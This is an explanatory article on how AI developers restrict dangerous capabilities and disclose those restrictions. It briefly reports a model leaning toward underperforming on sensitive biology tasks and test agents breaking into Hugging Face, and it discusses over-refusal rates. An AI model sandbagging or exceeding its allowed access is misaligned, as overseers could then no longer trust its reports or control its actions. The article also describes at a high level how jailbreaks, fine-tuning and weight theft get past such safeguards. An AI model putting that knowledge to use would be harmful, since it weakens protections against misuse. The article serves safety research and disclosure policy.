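# Public disclosure of capabilities removed or restricted in released AI models

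## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model, and how is it done?

A capability restriction is a safety measure that makes a released artificial intelligence (AI) model less able to do a class of tasks, or more likely to refuse them. Developers apply these restrictions mainly in biology, chemistry, computer hacking and the development of AI itself. Knowledge in these fields can help attackers as well as researchers and defenders, and a company that offers a model to the public has little idea who is using it.

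Developers who restrict a model must decide how much to disclose about the restrictions. A vaccine researcher who gets a poor answer may want to know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the developer has blocked it. A regulator may want to know how much stronger the unblocked model is. But a precise account of a safeguard might help people get around it. Developers disclose some of this information in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

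Two versions of the same model can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public gets Fable 5, which has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. A small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The two score about equally well on tests that don't trigger the safeguards. On tests that do, Fable 5 scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model.

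That is only one way to restrict a model. Other methods either prevent the model from developing an ability or leave the ability in place and block access to it, and these differences matter for disclosure.

### From training text to released product

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. The loss measures its prediction error. The model tends to pick up whatever abilities the text contains, without anyone choosing them one at a time.

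After pretraining, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say this stage mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

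When deploying a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). It can then run other software around the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The download doesn't include any software the developer ran around the model.

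A developer can remove or restrict a capability at each stage. Before pretraining, the developer can filter the training text. After pretraining, it can try to make the model unlearn a subject, or train it to refuse requests. At deployment, it can block or redirect requests, or worsen the answers without telling users.

### Removed and suppressed capabilities

A capability is removed if the model's weights no longer contain it or never did. It is suppressed if the weights still contain it but training or outside filters keep it from being used. A user who gets no useful answer may not be able to tell which is the case.

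Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the distinction an exact form. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U$ a procedure that is supposed to erase the fact. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

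$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowledge of one quantity narrows down another. In words: had the true year been 1949 instead of 1948, the treated weights would have come out no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

Researchers cannot compute this quantity directly for a real model, so they try to restore the ability and treat quick recovery as evidence that it was never removed. Failure to restore it is weaker evidence of removal, since a better attempt might succeed. The definition also fits isolated facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger limit it to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can work out many others from general knowledge. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure relies partly on such inference, so the removal of abilities like this is probably a matter of degree.

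### Filtering the training data

In filtering, the developer removes material before pretraining the model. The developer picks a subject the model should not learn, runs a program over the training text to find passages on that subject, discards them, and pretrains on the rest. Finding the passages is the hard part, because a pretraining collection holds at least hundreds of millions of documents and, for example, ordinary biology shares much of its vocabulary with dangerous biology.

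*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 6.9-billion-parameter models that the researchers trained from scratch. They targeted knowledge that correlates with the ability to build biological weapons but is harmless enough to discuss in public. They measured this knowledge with part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

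The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for keywords that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subject. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage without further review. Documents containing two or more of the keywords could then go to a small model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which classified them by their actual subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run.

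O'Brien and colleagues compared a stricter and a milder version of the filter. The stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the keyword list caught, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final phase. The milder version filtered the pretraining text the same way but used the second stage in the final phase, where it discarded only 4.96%. They also trained a third model of the same design on the unfiltered text. All three models trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come from the filter rather than the amount of training.

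The filtered models did no better than chance on the target knowledge when the test hid the answer options, and somewhat better than chance when they could compare them. The team saw no loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning. To test whether the knowledge stayed out, the team trained the models further (fine-tuning) on about 300 million tokens of the text that the filter was meant to catch, for up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times what O'Brien and colleagues found for safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

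O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone equipped to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training text on the dangerous subject. WMDP cost over $200,000 to build, even though it is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The models were also small and lightly trained by commercial standards, and multiple-choice questions measure recall better than practical skill.

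Even with a better filter, a model could still use information on the filtered subject that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the subject and put a passage with the answer into the prompt. The filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. Filtering had removed the stored knowledge but not the ability to read and use a text on the subject. A model with web search can therefore regain some of what the filter withheld, although they note that a person could run the same search without the model. They also found that filtering worked poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, and they suspect that it works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents.

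Filtering whole documents can miss small amounts of unwanted text. When OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, some contained stray French sentences, and the model learned basic French. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models of the size they could train, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, show no measurable dangerous ability. Their largest token-filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in the subjects the models were supposed to keep.

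Collateral loss, the unintended drop in legitimate abilities, shows up in the subjects closest to the one being removed. In experiments on mid-sized models, Rathi and Radford varied how aggressively the filter removed text. They found that token filtering could remove as much medical knowledge as document filtering while losing less biology knowledge, though some was still lost. *Deep Ignorance* also warns that its filters remove a good deal of text and may change a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

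*DETER* (2026) extends this approach by combining token filtering with a training signal that counteracts learning of the unwanted subject during pretraining. Its experiments stop at about one billion parameters and again use medicine, so the trend that the effect grows with model size remains an extrapolation for hazardous abilities.

A filtered model seems ignorant, and its answers do not show that anything was deliberately left out. Rathi and Radford's model, for example, was about a tenth as correct as the baseline when answering consumers' medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how well it worked.

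### Unlearning after training

Developers use unlearning to try to get the same result from a finished model. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a model could forget a person's data without a costly new training run. The developer collects a forget set of text on the unwanted subject and a retain set of text that represents everything else. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set.

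The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their test in 2024. It works on activations, the lists of numbers into which each layer of the network turns each token on its way through. Write $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the activations of the original model at a chosen layer for token $t$, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for those of the model under treatment. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a random direction of length one, drawn once and then held fixed, and $c$ a number that sets how large the disturbance should be. For texts $x$ from the forget set, each with $L_x$ tokens, the forget loss is

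$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right].$$

For texts from the retain set it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

and the training minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

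The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless pattern with unusually large values, which later layers process poorly. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the retain loss counts. The method changes weights in only three layers.

RMU appeared to work very well. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Two larger models gave similar results. Li and colleagues also used simple statistical read-outs to search the treated models' activations for traces of the knowledge, and found little above chance. But scores on the related subjects of introductory virology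 and computer security also fell. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always make unlearning the last step before release.

Deeb and Roger later tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They took sets of facts that do not help in guessing one another, applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained the model on four fifths and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, it could recover them only if they were still in the weights. For facts from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of their earlier accuracy under every method tested, including RMU. Facts that the researchers had added shortly before unlearning were harder to recover, which suggests that studies using added facts overstate how well unlearning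 works.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the removed knowledge, and that unlearning also had a notable effect on general abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), attacks undid every unlearning method tested. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that compressing a model to save memory, a routine operation, can restore the knowledge by accident, and describes the cause of this fragility as still poorly understood.

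So unlearning has mostly suppressed knowledge rather than removed it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026) supports the view that existing methods hide knowledge much as ordinary safety training does. It also describes a side effect that an attentive user might notice. A treated model can start reacting to the forgotten terms themselves and give noticeably worse answers to harmless questions that contain them.

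### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is the oldest and most familiar restriction. The developer collects requests that the model should refuse and trains it on examples of suitable refusals. People or another model then rate its answers, and further training uses those ratings to favour refusing those requests and helping with the rest. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not target the underlying knowledge, so the ability stays in the weights.

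Developers rely on this fact in their own safety tests. For much of its biological testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness training, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered.

Refusals are also comparatively easy to undo. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, have worked against many generations of refusal-trained models, and a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove refusals from an open-weight model. The side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the areas covered by its general usage rules.

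Users can easily tell when a model refuses a request, but a model that simply tries less hard gives no such sign. Anthropic noticed that even its helpful-only version showed some tendency to consider underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though it judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

### Classifiers and fallback

A classifier here is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and flags those in a restricted class. Some classifiers also read the main model's activations. When the classifier flags a request, the system can block it or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model and returns that model's answer.

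OpenAI built such a system around GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. It also used automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Fable 5 has a similar system, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and for work that would speed up frontier AI development.

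A classifier leaves the ability intact in the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without the classifier can use it. The classifier is the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary users have to get past it, and opinions differ on how hard that is. Rathi and Radford write that such defences can be beaten by jailbreaks that take little effort to find. Anthropic, after tests by its own staff and outsiders, calls breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is also judging a newer system than the ones Rathi and Radford considered. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, which still contain them.

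Collateral loss comes from false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags as restricted. Every classifier trades these off against restricted requests that it misses. Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner and promised better precision later, in effect accepting more false positives for a time. OpenAI warned that its monitors might flag legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to security. Flagged users still get a useful answer, but only at the level of the fallback model, GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.8, so their loss depends on how capable that model is.

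The developer decides what the user sees. In Anthropic's apps, a notice names the model that took over. Its API by default blocks the request and returns a category of reason, but a programmer can opt for fallback instead. OpenAI recorded the substitute model in its API logs. At first it showed users a message only in a trial version of its command-line tool, and it planned to add one to other products within days. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists a message that the request needs additional safety checks and that a faster, possibly less capable model is available. A developer can also restrict the customer. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, enough suspicious activity can lead the company to limit access temporarily while it reviews the activity.

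### Hidden degradation

Hidden degradation means lowering the quality of an answer without telling the user. A detector still has to pick out which requests get a weaker answer. That answer appears under the same model's name, and developers can produce it in at least three ways.

The simplest is to alter the prompt. Software adds instructions to the user's request, or rewrites it, before the model receives it.

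A steering vector changes a model's internal activations as it runs. Researchers find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, often by comparing activations on texts that show the behaviour with those on texts that do not. While the model answers, the system replaces the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer with $\mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the activations are pushed and whether they move along $\mathbf{v}$ or against it.

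The third way is to train a small set of added weights, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In the common low-rank form, the developer leaves a large table of weights $W$ unchanged and trains two thin tables $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. The addition is tiny compared with the model, and the developer can switch it on for some requests and off for others.

*Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's first plan for requests about frontier AI development listed these three techniques. The company replaced that plan with a visible fallback within days. All three techniques leave the original weights unchanged, so they suppress the ability only while the developer keeps intervening, and it returns in full afterward.

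False positives do more harm when a model gives subtly worse answers than when it openly refuses, because a user who is refused can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, while one who gets a worse answer may act on it. A single answer would rarely reveal the intervention, since models make mistakes for many reasons. To detect it, an outsider would need many comparisons with a version known to be free of it.

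| Method | Removed or suppressed? | How easily the ability returns | Collateral loss | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Largely removed | Slowly, with much further training on the subject; partly at once if the prompt supplies the knowledge | Small in tests so far; greatest in neighbouring subjects | Ignorance that looks natural |
| Unlearning | Mostly suppressed | Quickly, with a little further training | Neighbouring subjects; harmless questions with forgotten terms | Odd or poor answers near the subject |
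| Refusal training | Suppressed | Through jailbreaks, or a little further training | Refusal of harmless requests | An open refusal, as a rule |
| Classifiers, with block or fallback | Suppressed | At once without the classifier; otherwise only by evading it | False positives | A block or change of model, if the developer shows it |
| Hidden degradation | Suppressed | At once when the intervention stops | Worse answers to wrongly flagged users, who do not know it | Very little without systematic comparison |

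Developers combine these methods, as OpenAI did with refusals and monitors. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend combining safeguards. They found that a post-training safeguard could stop filtered models from using dangerous text in the prompt, although no combination they tried withstood every attack. A released model's poor performance in a restricted field may therefore result from several measures, as well as from a lack of ability unrelated to them.

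### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed doing this with unlearning. The public would get the model after unlearning, while approved virologists and security professionals would get the original. Li and colleagues said the main difficulty is that the developer has to establish who an applicant is and what the applicant intends, which banks call "know your customer".

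OpenAI and Anthropic both now run such schemes. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* began with identity checks for individuals, company applications for whole teams, and an invitation-only tier for researchers who need still more permissive models. OpenAI has since renamed it Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted defenders of critical software and has announced a separate programme for biology. In September it again released a pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as one model with two levels of safeguards.

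The method used to remove or restrict a capability affects how hard it is to give trusted users access to it. A developer that uses classifiers only has to relax them for certain accounts. If the developer filtered the training data instead, the model has no hidden ability to unlock, and the developer would have to train a second model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the easier option of keeping the missing knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when a trusted user asks. This would make use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use the missing knowledge if it is supplied later.

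### What a developer can disclose

A developer can disclose three separate facts about any of these restrictions: that it exists, when it acts on a particular request, and how much it reduces the model's ability.

The existence of a removal or restriction is the easiest fact about it to disclose. One sentence in the system card is enough, as when Anthropic lists the topics that trigger Fable 5's classifiers. When a developer has filtered the training data, such a sentence may be the only evidence outsiders ever get, because the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge look like ordinary ignorance.

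A developer can disclose when a restriction acts by notifying users, at the time of use, that it has affected their request. This suits methods that act on single requests, but not data filtering, which happens before the model exists and affects all later questions about the subject equally. A developer can also disclose that a restriction exists without telling users when it acts, as Anthropic first planned to do for Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

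The amount of ability lost is the hardest of the three to establish. Measuring it requires running the same tests on the released model and an unrestricted version, which is either the same model without the restriction or one trained as similarly as possible. If the restriction is a classifier, the developer only needs to switch it off. If it is a data filter, someone must pretrain a second model on the unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues did this at 6.9 billion parameters, but for a leading commercial model it would cost about as much as training the original. When flagged requests fall back to a substitute model that the developer has named, outsiders can get a rougher answer by testing the substitute. This shows them how capable the model handling those requests is, but not how much more capable the unrestricted model would have been.

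## What do developers now say about the capabilities they restrict?

Some developers mention a restriction in a single clause of a launch post, while others publish test scores for both the restricted and unrestricted versions of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much more about the safeguards they place around a finished model than about the abilities they tried to keep out of the weights during training. Developers of some biological models have been more specific, stating which sequences they left out of the training data.

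### Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws by itself. The company said it would first test new cyber safeguards on less capable models, and a week later it released the first of these, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at hacking than Mythos Preview. It added in parentheses that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning efforts to lower them while leaving other abilities alone.

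That sentence gives the subject, cybersecurity, and the stage, training, but not the method. Anthropic could have filtered the pretraining text, used unlearning, or left practice tasks on hacking out of post-training. The sentence also gives no figure for the effect. Nor is it clear from the sentence whether the released model contains the result, since a company can try something during training and then drop it. The press took the remark as a firmer claim than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports this news under the heading that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities".

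The model's test results don't show whether the reduction worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger thezvi puts the model's cyber ability at about the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Other abilities improved, some by a lot. The Decoder reports, for example, that the score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. If hacking skill normally improves along with everything else, the flat cyber result could mean that the reduction worked, but it could also mean that this round of training would have added little hacking skill anyway. Only a second model, trained the same way but without the attempted reduction, could show which explanation is right.

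Opus 4.7 also came with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and Anthropic invited security professionals to apply to a Cyber Verification Program for legitimate work. When a professional gets poor help from Opus 4.7, the cause may be either these safeguards or a gap in the model's skill.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, may be a second case of restriction through training. Anthropic describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker in offensive hacking and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If so, these capabilities were removed rather than suppressed.

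### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has disclosed much more about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share the same weights, so Anthropic can test the unrestricted version by leaving the classifiers off. In the system card, Anthropic says which version it used for each test. It used Mythos 5 to test what the underlying model can do and Fable 5 to test what the public would get.

The card also describes the restricted subjects. Anthropic says the AI development classifier targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and specialised chips, and should not affect most other AI research. For biology, Fable 5 has two sets of classifiers. The older set, which Anthropic has used on all its recent leading models, blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. The newer set sends questions at the frontier of biological research to the fallback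 model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The following scores all come from the system card.

| Test | What it measures | Mythos 5, without safeguards | Fable 5, with safeguards | Opus 4.8, the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that end in a full working exploit | 88.4% | No score given | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Share of the stages of an attack completed | 78% | No score given | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | No score given | 61.5% |
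| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | No score given | 78.1% |
| Virology questions with images | Specialist knowledge (expert average 0.221) | 0.56 | No score given | 0.47 |
| BioMysteryBench, harder part | Data problems that human experts could not solve | 46.1% | No score given | 40.0% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Errors found and fixed in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | No score given | 59.6% |
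| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Programming tasks at a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Difficult software repairs | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Anthropic uses Opus 4.8's cybersecurity scores as Fable 5's because the classifiers fired consistently during testing. It concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no advantage over the older model.

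The card also reports, however, that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, in tests that allowed up to 300, so Fable 5 had already done some of the work with its full capabilities. An attempt that starts on Fable 5 and continues on Opus 4.8 might go further than one that Opus 4.8 makes alone. The cyber section has no score for such mixed attempts, so the equivalence with Opus 4.8 is a plausible inference that Anthropic has not measured directly.

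The amount of ability withheld also depends heavily on the test. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is less than six percentage points on CyberGym but almost eighty on the Firefox test. Anthropic says that in the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gains partial control of the program but rarely turns it into a finished attack, whereas Mythos 5 usually does.

Anthropic describes in detail what the unrestricted model can do in biology. One exercise involved six biologists with doctorates, of whom three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each was paired with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease using Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team, and the expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working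 days without AI. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the exercise gave Anthropic its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare expertise, the ability the company was most worried about releasing. No team used Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so the exercise cannot show how much of that help the public version still gives.

A working biologist can also use the card to estimate the possible loss. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on ordinary life-science tasks that matter for research and drug development. It beat Opus 4.8 by 3.9 points in organic chemistry, 8.2 on a test of inferring what a molecule does from its structure, and 11 on questions about patents. A user would lose roughly those amounts if Fable 5's classifiers flagged every such question. The actual loss depends on how often the classifiers flag legitimate work in each field, and the life-science results do not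 include that rate.

Terminal-Bench comes closer to measuring collateral loss directly, because Anthropic ran both versions on it. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, while Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6, a lead about 70% smaller. Anthropic attributes such differences to the production safeguards, including fallback. Some of the tasks may have involved security work that Anthropic meant to restrict, so part of the drop may have been intended. On SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified, the two versions scored almost the same.

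Collateral loss is hard to define in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Anthropic writes that its blocks deliberately cover dual-use work, meaning work that could serve either side. It recommends Opus 4.8, through the Cyber Verification Program, to people who need help with such work. When Fable 5 declines to help a defender with dual-use work, Anthropic would count the safeguard as working properly, so a false-positive rate based on its definition would not include that refusal.

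The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked parts of this account. It tried early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had done, but failed to complete one on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that its networks had no active defenders. In a separate test of Fable 5's final safeguards, AISI got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack from the model, though not reliably a complete one.

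Other checks were more favourable. Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, so the result applies to Fable 5 only indirectly. About 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, though two succeeded on particular tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

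A user who sees the fallback notice can also look up the Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic (2026) reports separate tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept this pairing for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but having two names for one set of weights can confuse comparisons between companies. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI's launch table compares its model with Fable 5.1 but takes some of the Claude cyber scores from Mythos, which OpenAI mentions only in a footnote. Mythos is the right choice for judging how dangerous the underlying models are, but a customer choosing a product would see scores that the public version of Claude cannot reach.

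### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI requires safeguards even for internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

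The published scores mostly describe cybersecurity ability without restrictions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version will review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a small program to prove that a flaw can be exploited. The Next Web (2026) adds that safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like offensive security, and that companies have no access until an administrator switches the model on. OpenAI has told customers which kinds of requests it restricts, but the 100% score does not show how well the public version would do on the same test.

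OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Outside testers using an ordinary account would therefore learn little about how the model responds to flagged users.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects or add excessive warnings, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. But OpenAI runs these evaluations without system-level safeguards, to study the model's own behaviour, so the results leave out false positives from the classifiers around it. Those could matter a good deal to security workers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

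Irregular, an outside security company, confirmed the jump in ability in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On FrontierCyber, a test with real security objectives and no planted flaws, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level. On a second test, of complete attacks with several stages, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These results compare two generations of model, so they support OpenAI's claim that there was something new to restrict but don't measure the restriction.

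OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra that OpenAI trained specifically for authorised research on software flaws. This training sets the arrangement apart from Anthropic's, in which Fable 5 corresponds to Astra and Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Cyber. Part of the training taught GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to test. OpenAI had particular reason to set this limit, because in July agents in its own test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

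Because of the extra training, GPT-6 Cyber is not simply Astra without restrictions. If it does better on a task, it may have refused less, or it may have learned more about hacking. A lower score could reflect its training to stay in scope. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company trained the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber both to improve at specialised tasks and to refuse less often. The difference in performance between such a model and its public counterpart therefore cannot measure what the public lost.

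According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. They also reportedly used it to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Mozilla's classification gives some independent support for the Firefox claim. These counts show that the model is useful to experts, but measuring how much it differs from Astra would require results from the same search by Astra.

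OpenAI offers a closer match to Anthropic's pair, though less prominently. Axios reports that in August the Blue tier of Daybreak, the company's trusted-access programme, gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Anyone with access to both the ordinary and Blue versions could run the same tests on each, and the difference in results would come from the guardrails. This would not measure the effect of any refusals OpenAI had trained into the model itself. A comparison with the Red tier's specially trained cyber models would again mix the effects of guardrails and training.

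### Open-weight and biological models

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to restrict the training data, because their classifiers are not included in the download. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in August 2025. It wrote in the model card that it had filtered the pretraining text to remove mainly hazardous biological knowledge, using a filter it had earlier used for GPT-4o.

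OpenAI published neither the filter's rules nor any results for an unfiltered version of gpt-oss. It did train the larger model further in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it, and judged that it stayed below the company's High level of risk. This test is relevant to whether the release was safe, but it does not show what the filter contributed, since a model trained on unfiltered text might have stayed below that level too.

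Even so, OpenAI was more specific there than in the release of Astra, its latest flagship. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data, and the only example it gives is reducing personal information. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but doesn't say which subjects, if any, it filtered. Neither statement rules out a filter on dangerous material.

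The developers of two biological models described their omissions more exactly. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences, as a language model learns from text, and can predict the effects of changes or propose new sequences. EvolutionaryScale, a protein-model company, released ESM3-open in 2024 as the open version of a larger family. The company trained it without sequences from viruses or sequences connected to a United States government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model, in 2025. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

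Developers of biological models can say exactly what they left out because biologists already have names for it. A virologist can tell whether a virus infects animals, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which paragraphs would have triggered the gpt-oss filter. Evo 2's developers also published the training data, so outsiders can check for themselves that the genomes are missing.

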